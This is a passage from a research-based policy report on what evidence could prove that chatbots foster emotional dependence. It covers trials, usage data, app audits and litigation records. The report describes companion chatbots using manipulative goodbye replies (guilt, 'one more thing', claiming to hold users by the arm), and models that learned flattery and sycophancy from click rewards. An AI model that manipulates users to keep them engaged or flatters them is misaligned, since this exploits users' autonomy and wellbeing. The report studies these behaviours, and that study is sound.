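Companies can also compare versions on live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Meta randomly assigned users to different versions for seven days at a time. In one test, both versions came from the same starting model, but one was trained on prompts from more recent conversations. Engagement was 10.6% higher among active users of that version. Meta could presumably have isolated the effect of a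 suspect reward signal in the same way. But it measured engagement, and a week is too short to find out whether anyone has become dependent.

Meta also tried training models to predict users' reactions. People often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model that predicted those clicks learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues recognised this as the problem OpenAI had reported. They decided against using the clicks as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but kept them as an extra score for choosing training examples.

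An authority should start with simulated users, because releasing a version it suspects of causing dependence would put real people at risk. Outside researchers could run these comparisons on openly released models, such as the small Meta model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained. To find out what happened in the invented company's own model, an authority would need the company's training data and earlier versions of the model, or the power to make the company run the comparison.

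### What this evidence proves in law

Tests of a model's replies can prove that a technique exists. A transcript of one forbidden reply to a minor may be enough under New York's law, but an authority applying the AI Act would want to see the same behaviour in many conversations, so that the company could not dismiss it as a fluke.

A paired comparison can also prove what caused the behaviour. If a company called its chatbot's warmth "merely incidental" under the European Commission's guidelines, the comparison would help to answer it by showing that the warmth appears when the company rewards clicks and disappears when it stops. But the same evidence could weaken a case under a law that requires human design or intent, because clearer proof that training produced the behaviour also makes it more believable that nobody at the company chose it. Washington's rule on "designed" praise may have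 this requirement.

Foreseeability is easier to prove now than it was a few years ago. A company that began training on users' clicks in early 2023 could argue that the danger was still largely theoretical. By the end of 2024, Williams and colleagues had shown that a model could learn to target susceptible users, and in May 2025 OpenAI publicly linked clicks to sycophancy and sycophancy to emotional over-reliance. *Rushes* (2026), which presents a dataset for modelling what engages people in interactive stories, warns that methods for optimising engagement could serve addictive design. A company that adopts such a signal in December 2026 can still point to the mixed results on ratings, but those results concern the size of the effect and do not make the risk unforeseeable.

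System cards help establish what a careful company does, which matters under the EU's general clause on unfair practices. OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since late 2025. That makes it harder for a competitor to argue that such a check is impossible or unheard of, though one company's practice does not set a standard for the whole industry.

This kind of evidence cannot prove that anyone's decisions were distorted or that anyone was harmed. The users in these tests are simulated, so they cannot lose friends or struggle to cancel a subscription. Suppose the comparison shows that the invented company's click-trained version discourages lonely users from leaving 12 times as often as the other version. Some of the 100,000 real people may have ignored those replies, and others may have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Even the proposed KIDS Act, under which a behaviour need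 only be "likely to create emotional dependencies", would require evidence of how such replies affect children.

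## What controlled experiments with people can show

Evidence of dependence has to come from real people, but comparing heavy users with light users can't by itself show whether using a chatbot makes people lonely or loneliness makes them use it more. A randomised trial can separate these explanations, because researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a chatbot, or to no chatbot, so the groups should be similar at the start. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, what they were assigned probably caused the difference.

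The invented company's monthly test is a controlled experiment if it randomly assigns users to the old and new versions, but it measures only ratings and return visits, not dependence.

### Measuring dependence with questionnaires

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking people how much they agree with statements about their use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven such questionnaires, each supported by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 statements on topics such as preoccupation and loss of control.

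These questionnaires give consistent results, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some measure emotional reliance on a chatbot and others measure reliance on AI for university work, according to *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, which also calls for more evidence that scores predict later problems or respond to change. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that some studies used scales for other kinds of dependence without adapting them, and some never defined what they were measuring.

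A questionnaire that is poor at identifying dependent individuals might still detect, in a trial, that one version of a chatbot makes people more dependent than another. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who described themselves as dependent mostly disagreed with the questionnaire's statements, but less strongly than everyone else did. On "I rely too much on AI chatbots", their median answer was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for the others.

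Significant harm is harder to prove. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off, so no score shows that a person needs help. An authority would still have to prove a consequence such as insomnia or depression.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. One questionnaire measured emotional dependence, including distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another measured compulsive or otherwise problematic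 use.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Long conversations may have made people dependent, or people may have talked longer because they were becoming dependent.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups were less alarming. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but scored slightly lower on dependence, by an estimated 0.11. The estimated difference between the neutral voice and text was also small, with the voice group scoring 0.07 lower. People assigned personal topics scored 0.06 lower on dependence than those who could discuss anything, although they were slightly lonelier.

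These estimates adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking for longer, this adjustment removes part of the effect that an authority wants to measure. There was also little dependence to detect, since the average score after the first week was 1.45, close to the minimum. The trial had no group without a chatbot.

A company could cite this trial as evidence that a more engaging feature does not necessarily make people more dependent. An authority could use the correlation with heavy use to justify an investigation, but not to prove causation.

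### Varying the chatbot's warmth

A trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is closer to the invented company's update, because it varied warmth itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, most of them at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal activity of an openly available Meta model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or public policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

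People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 6 points higher. Their reliance on the AI, which included wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions and acting on its advice, was less than 3 points higher.

The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, and 44% did. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, and on average the warmer versions of the chatbot drew no more goodbyes than the colder ones.

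Kirk and colleagues then looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they regard as a signal of dependency. 23% of participants showed this pattern. One extra person showed it for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The pattern is a change in people's ratings, and does not establish that anyone found it hard to cut down their use or saw less of their friends.

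This trial would be useful under an effect-based rule. The researchers made the model warm deliberately, but participants would presumably have reacted the same way if training had made it equally warm by accident. An authority could cite the trial as evidence that a behaviour is "likely to create emotional dependencies" under the proposed KIDS Act, though the authority would have to explain why results from adults apply to children.

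The trial is much weaker evidence of significant harm, because four weeks with a warmer model made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. A company could also object that the cold versions were colder than most chatbots on the market, whereas its own update may have made a fairly warm chatbot a little warmer. Such an update could even have reduced attachment, since attachment in the trial peaked at moderate warmth and was lower with the warmest version.

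The trial also showed that short product tests overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that still selects its models on early ratings would find it harder to argue that those ratings reliably show what users want.

#### Whether memory increases attachment

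Trials with adults offer only limited support for the proposed KIDS Act's restriction on chatbots' memory. Memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reported a similar result. In that study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a profile from a survey, and a third group's had neither.

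People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores ordinarily vary), whether or not it knew anything about them. To test over-reliance, the researchers had the chatbot suggest impossible uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of these suggestions than the others did, but the rate at which they revealed personal information grew faster.

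After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice. This could be an early sign of displacement, but every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or taking part in the study caused it. Five days is also too short to test the effects of a companion that remembers years of someone's life.

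### Flattery and other relationships

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether flattering chatbots take the place of other people. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The researchers asked participants whom they would turn to for advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives, rather than giving them a dependence questionnaire.

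People usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations, compared with the neutral one. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 58th place. The effect is small, but it may be larger for a commercial product because the study's chatbots forgot each conversation.

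The sycophantic chatbot changed how participants felt about their relationships, but they did not spend less time with other people. The trial therefore did not find the displacement of human contact that dependence requires. An authority could use the trial to show that flattery affects whom people want to consult, but it would need more evidence to show that they could no longer decide freely.

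In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. This supports a company's claim that it is giving people what they want, and also shows why selecting chatbots by user preference would favor flattering ones.

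In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked with a sycophantic model trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. These findings don't establish the dependence claimed in the title, because people can intend to use a model again without depending on it.

### When users say goodbye

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's reply can change a decision comes from a much shorter interaction. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025) first tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

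In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The companions made users feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something they would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding them back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims affect its app's behaviour. That is plausible, but one app is a small sample, and the replies don't show whether anyone wrote the tactics or a model learned them in training.

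The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. After a 15-minute conversation, each participant sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people talking longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a polite farewell. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

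Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send extra messages after the other replies as well. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot claimed to be holding them by the arm.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and judged the company. Needy and coercive replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The "one more thing" reply had none of these effects, although people recognised it as manipulative. A regulator that waited for complaints might therefore miss the tactic that works best.

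An authority could use these experiments to show that a reply distorted a decision to leave. That would be especially useful under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would treat continued use of a service as a transactional decision. The company could object that the researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have been eager to leave. The repeated attempts to leave are a good answer to that. But staying an extra minute and a half is neither dependence nor significant harm, and these experiments don't show that it leads to either.

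### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can take away something people already use instead of exposing them to a feature that might harm them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

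Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

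This is better evidence of displacement than the flattery trial, and it concerns general assistants used mostly for work and information. The two trials don't contradict each other, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared people who all had a chatbot, while Zhao and colleagues compared people who could use AI with people who could not.

The removal trial provides weaker evidence about dependence. It found no significant difference in problematic use at follow-up. Everyone who took part had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop probably stayed away. Because the trial removed every assistant at once, it can't show that a particular company's design caused the loneliness. It could help an authority establish that heavy reliance on AI harms people socially, but that would only be background in a case about warmer replies.

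Trials that give people a chatbot help assess the benefits a company might claim under the US unfairness test. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new students at the University of British Columbia texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only texting a person reduced loneliness. Because the chatbot was designed to be an ideal friend, the result weakens the claim that companionship justifies the risk. It doesn't rule out benefits for people who have nobody to text.

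Companion apps may also be less habit-forming than their critics assume. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to daily conversations with Replika or to word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial with this design and 183 participants, in which the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later. But the researchers paid people to take part every day and asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information, which may have prevented the kind of relationship that worries regulators.

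### Whether small effects add up

These trials last for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a reason for an authority to be cautious about arguing that a small effect after a month will become a large one after several years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different treatments. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

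The covert arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the group never encountered an argument about basic income.

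That last figure limits the comparison with dependence. A chatbot can argue about basic income only when the subject comes up, but it can be warm in every reply. Dependence is also a habit rather than an opinion, so it may develop differently. Still, the trial shows that months of exposure do not guarantee a large effect, so an authority should measure whether effects accumulate rather than assume that they do.

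The warmth trial shows why it is risky to extend a short trend. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by almost 2 points a week on a 100-point scale across all versions. If that continued for a year, the average would pass the top of the scale. Much of the rise also came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed Character.AI users for about a year, but it did not assign use at random and only 37% of the original participants returned.

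### People whom an average misses

Trials can miss effects on a small group, as the invented company's monthly test does. If 1% of the participants in the warmth trial were as vulnerable as the company's lonely users, there would be about 20 such people spread across five versions of the model, too few for the trial to reliably detect an effect that occurred only in them.

Researchers can't assume that vulnerable people always fare worse. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who were more dependent at the start ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who had used companion apps before, though this was only a correlation. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they gave up AI, while their daily minutes of use beforehand made no difference. An authority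 concerned about a particular group therefore needs a trial with enough people from that group and a comparison planned in advance.

### Trials with children and people in distress

Researchers cannot ethically give 15-year-olds or adults in a crisis a chatbot for a year to test a suspicion that it will make them dependent. Even trials with ordinary adults require safeguards, which can make the results less realistic. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in conversations, so they instructed it not to. That was the right decision, but it meant the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the pilot had.

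Researchers can use less risky methods to answer narrower questions. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared how adolescents responded to a chatbot with a friendly, relational style and one that was open about being a machine. More of them preferred the relational style, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety. This suggests which adolescents a warm chatbot might attract, but doesn't show that it would make them dependent.

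A removal trial could go further with little new risk. The invented company could ask existing users for consent, give half of them a plainer version for a month, and compare how many in each group managed to cut down when they wanted to. With children, researchers would also need parents' permission and a way to notice distress quickly. Removing warmth is not always safe, since some Replika users reacted with something like grief when Replika's maker withdrew erotic role-play. A gradual change that users could reverse would reduce that danger.

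A trial that removes the warmer replies can also miss their effect, because a habit can outlast its cause. People might remain dependent after the chatbot became plainer, so the two groups could end up the same even if the warmer replies had created the dependence. To test whether they had, the company could start some new users on the warmer version and others on the plainer one, then compare them.

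Companies already run such comparisons on live users, including some who are lonely or distressed. It would be odd to prohibit a careful trial designed to detect harm while allowing a commercial test, like the invented company's, that doesn't measure it. An authority could require the company to ask consenting users a few questions about sleep, friendships and failed attempts to stop, and to end the test early if the answers worsened. It would still be unacceptable to test a version the company already believed to be harmful.

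## What observation of deployed systems and surveys can show

The records of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can reveal a group too small for a trial of 2,000 people to detect. They also show how people behave when no researcher has recruited or paid them. But users decide how much they use a chatbot, so usage data are better for measuring how common a pattern is than for explaining it.

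### Signs of attachment in ChatGPT conversations

Alongside a linked randomised trial, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). A language model classified each conversation by answering questions from a set of 25, such as whether the user seemed lonely or might depend on the chatbot for emotional support. If it answered yes to a broad question, it went on to related narrower ones, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name.

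Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations, which an average across all users would have hidden.

The classifiers make mistakes, and the team checked each one against only a small set of examples. But the labels corresponded to what people reported about themselves. Among around 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often than others did.

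Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most showed steady or declining signs of emotional use, while a small group showed more over time. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase. An authority could use such a trend to decide which users to study more closely, but not to prove that ChatGPT had changed them.

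### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The same share would now be 1.8 million people, although the share may have changed. OpenAI said that its October 2025 update had reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%.

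The estimate covers one week. The number of people who show signs of attachment over a year is no higher if they are the same people every week, but much higher if attachment comes and goes.

Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are attached, and a classifier finds 900 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. That 0.1% is 999 people, so more than half of those flagged would not be attached. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

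Even a perfect count of attached users would not show how many users are dependent. OpenAI's internal guide to emotional reliance covers exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to displacement. But the published figure covers only "potentially heightened" attachment, and doesn't show whether anyone had tried to cut down on using ChatGPT. It may also miss people who can't make a decision without it but feel no affection for it.

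### Emotional use and reliance on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people had them. If 100 people have 100 conversations each, 2.9% is 290 conversations. Each person could have had about three of them, or three people who talk to Claude about little else could have had nearly all of them.

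Anthropic noticed that long conversations which began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship. This supports laws that cover general assistants, because a person can start using one for advice and end up treating it as a companion. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, however, and acknowledged that this made emotional dependency difficult to study.

*Who's in Charge?* measured reliance more directly, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated reliance in the rest as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A moderate rating meant the user had difficulty functioning without AI and felt distress when it was unavailable.

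About 3,850 conversations, or one in 390, were rated as showing moderate or severe reliance. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 257,000 of them a day, though one person might account for many. In some of the severe cases, people asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the moderate and severe cases contained signs that the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

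This comes closer to measuring dependence than OpenAI's estimate does, but a single conversation can be misleading. Someone who writes late at night that they can't cope without Claude may cope well the next day. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a mild case, which the total leaves out, into a moderate one, which it counts.

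The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs or in which they handed over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that selects replies by immediate ratings could therefore favour conversations that leave people worse off. However, when the researchers tested a scoring model of the kind used in training, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

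Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and it was twice as high when users pushed back against Claude's answer as when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to create new training scenarios, and its next model was sycophantic half as often in a stress test on relationship advice. The company could not say how much of the improvement came from those scenarios. Still, it had found a problem that the low overall rate obscured and acted on it, which the invented company never tried to do.

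### Counting dark patterns in companion apps

Outside researchers usually can't study a company's conversation records without its permission or a legal right to the data, but they can install its app. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed the same script in each app, from opening an account to buying and cancelling a subscription, and returned after 4 and 25 hours away to see how the app responded. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of most of this and compared their notes.

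The researchers found 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned the information users received, such as a claim that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned choices, such as a large subscribe button next to a tiny X. The other 89 included levels users had to reach to unlock more "intimacy" with a character. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276.

They also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which an app presented its characters as having human traits such as feelings or a personal history. When the researcher announced a plan to delete Nomi, its character replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

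The totals are a poor guide to harm. A tiny X and a plea to stay each count once, although they may affect people very differently, and an app with more screens gives annotators more to count. The walk-throughs were short and used one new account per app in November 2025, so they could not show how a relationship develops over months. Rauh and colleagues note that their method examines an app's design, not how users respond to it.

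The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a July policy briefing on the same research, concedes that the effects on users are hard to confirm but treats the presence of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence of the designer's intent. That is reasonable for a system of levels, which somebody had to build, but much less convincing for a character's replies, since a model can learn to plead in training. The annotators attributed 84 of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism to the model's output and 67 to the interface, and could not classify the other 20. Their definition of a dark pattern also applies regardless of intent, so the total of 276 can't prove intent.

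An audit is most useful where the law lists forbidden features. Under the blacklist in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a recording of one prohibited screen could matter more than the total. If the invented company has no such screens, an audit of its interface would miss its warmer replies.

### When a company removes what people are attached to

In 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users were distressed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed a companion's personality. Users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

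Such episodes are called natural experiments because a change that users did not choose creates a comparison like one a researcher might set up. They provide evidence about attachment, since distress at separation is one of its markers. The GPT-4o case is closer to undesigned dependence, because the model's warmth came at least partly from training, whereas erotic role-play was a recognisable product feature.

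But a person can miss a chatbot without having been dependent on it. Some of those who complained may have had plenty of friends and no wish to use it less, and some had lost something they paid for. People who post complaints are also not a representative sample, because users who hardly noticed the change or felt relieved had less reason to write about it.

A company could learn much more from its own records than from the public protests, because the records let it compare heavy users with light ones. Suppose that after the old version was withdrawn, its heavy users went from 20 late-night sessions a month to 8, while people who had rarely used it stayed at 2. That would be good evidence that the old version had kept people up at night, provided the heavy users had not moved to a rival. The company could then ask both groups about their sleep and friendships.

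### Loneliness as a cause and an effect

In Gallup's 2026 survey of young people, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. dpa-AFX's *Study Raises Concerns Over Young People Using AI For Emotional Support* (2026) describes a similar link between seeking emotional support from chatbots and serious emotional problems.

Either finding could reflect reverse causation, because a lonely 16-year-old has more reason than a popular one to look for an artificial friend. Something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Using AI as a friend doesn't necessarily mean having no other friends, since about 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

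Surveys can ask about displacement, but the answers are hard to interpret. The Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* (김, 2026) describes a survey of 1,110 young jobseekers. When they had a worry, 26% turned first to generative AI, compared with 31% who turned to friends and 18% to family. These figures don't show whom, if anyone, they would have asked before chatbots existed. The report also covers a US survey in which half of those who took personal questions to chatbots said the conversations made them feel better when stressed or upset. People can judge their mood at the time fairly well, but they may not notice a friendship fading over a year.

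How researchers recruit people can also distort the results. Phang and colleagues wanted to survey users of ChatGPT's voice mode, which was at first available only on mobile devices. But the survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never used ChatGPT there, and those who saw it could ignore it.

Longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can at least show what came first. Researchers might compare people who were equally lonely in January and see whether those who used a chatbot much more were lonelier in April. They can also check whether people who were lonelier in January used chatbots more by April. The article *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use.

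That result makes it harder for a company to blame everything on the loneliness of the people who choose its product. But it doesn't prove the chatbot caused any of the loneliness. Someone whose marriage was failing in January might have turned to a chatbot then and become lonelier only after separating in March. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial by choosing at random who gave up AI for two weeks.

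Companies can also question whether these studies measure dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found a wide range of involvement with AI, but concluded that the studies had not demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. An authority should therefore avoid calling heavy users addicts and rely on specific facts, such as lost sleep or failed attempts to stop.

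### Scale, vulnerable groups and notice

Usage data can show that a problem affects more than a few people. But under both the AI Act and section 5 of the FTC Act, an authority could not assume that all 1.8 million users who may be attached to the chatbot had been injured. The numbers would be more useful under the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties, if those duties applied to the chatbot, because a regulator could ask what the company had done about a pattern in its own data.

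The data can also help identify who is at risk, which matters for the vulnerable-group test in EU consumer law. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. A company that can detect those signs will struggle to argue that it could not have identified vulnerable users. The Claude studies are much less useful for laws about minors, because Claude is open only to adults. For those laws, an authority would need surveys of young people or age-specific data from another company.

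Evidence that is too weak to prove causation can still put a company on notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with MIT in 2024. That work linked heavy use to worse outcomes. Reverse causation might explain the link, but a careful company would have wanted to find out before releasing a version that brought people back more often. The study was public by April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

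OpenAI had some warning of the protests over GPT-4o from the same research. In November 2024, nine months before OpenAI withdrew the model, surveyed users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress about them.

Published studies put competitors on notice too, including the invented company. But notice would not prove that the company's warmer replies caused any particular user's dependence. JCOTS found little evidence so far that could establish a causal link between design features and emotional harm across the population.

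## What company records, complaints and court cases can show

Every chatbot company can learn from published research that some users may become dependent. A company's records can prove when it learned that this was happening to its own users, and what it did next. Dependence may begin without anyone designing it, but a company makes a decision if it leaves the product unchanged after complaints, monitoring or staff warnings have revealed the problem.

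### When undesigned dependence becomes known

Suppose the invented company releases its warmer update in January. By March, 60 users have told the support desk that they can't stop talking to the chatbot. In May, an analyst breaks down the return rate and finds that the whole gain came from lonely and anxious people. In June, she asks her manager to hold back the next, even warmer version until someone has checked on these users. In July, senior managers read her request, note that a delay would mean fewer return visits, and release the new version.

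The January records support at most a claim of negligence. The July records prove knowledge because they show that the people who could have stopped the release understood the risk and accepted it.

Usage figures show when people's behaviour changed, but not whether anyone at the company looked at them. Test results can prove that the company had a safer version and rejected it. Emails can show what particular employees understood, and the minutes of a launch meeting can show whether a warning reached someone with the power to act. California, for example, allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing or approved it, so an analyst's email would not be enough without evidence from the launch meeting.

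The July decision would also weaken the company's position under several statutes. The company could hardly call the warmth "merely incidental" under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. Washington's rule covers praise "designed" to prolong use, and the state could point out that managers kept the praise after learning its effect. A court might still side with the company if it took "designed" to require purpose, since the managers accepted the dependence without wanting it.

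Companies can fairly object to this kind of evidence. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, most of which come to nothing, and lawyers who search millions of messages after a tragedy will probably find one that seems to have predicted it. Sixty complaints from 10 million users might justify investigating a product but not withdrawing it.

A sudden change can also do harm. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that lawyers for families suing the company worried about cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent. If the invented company had held back the July version, investigated for two months and then gradually made its replies plainer, it would have acted on the warning even though users noticed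 nothing at first.

### What a jury decided about Instagram and YouTube

The best example of a court separating carelessness from knowledge is a lawsuit that a woman known in court as K.G.M. brought against social media companies in 2023. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications for compulsive use that began when she was six. She said this use had led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

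On 25 March 2026, the jury answered seven questions about each company, recorded in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and its counterpart for YouTube. The first two were whether the company had been negligent in the "design or operation" of its service and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings:

- whether the company knew, or should reasonably have known, that the service was likely to be dangerous to a minor using it in a foreseeable way
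- whether it knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger
- whether it failed to warn them adequately
- whether a reasonable company would have warned them
- whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

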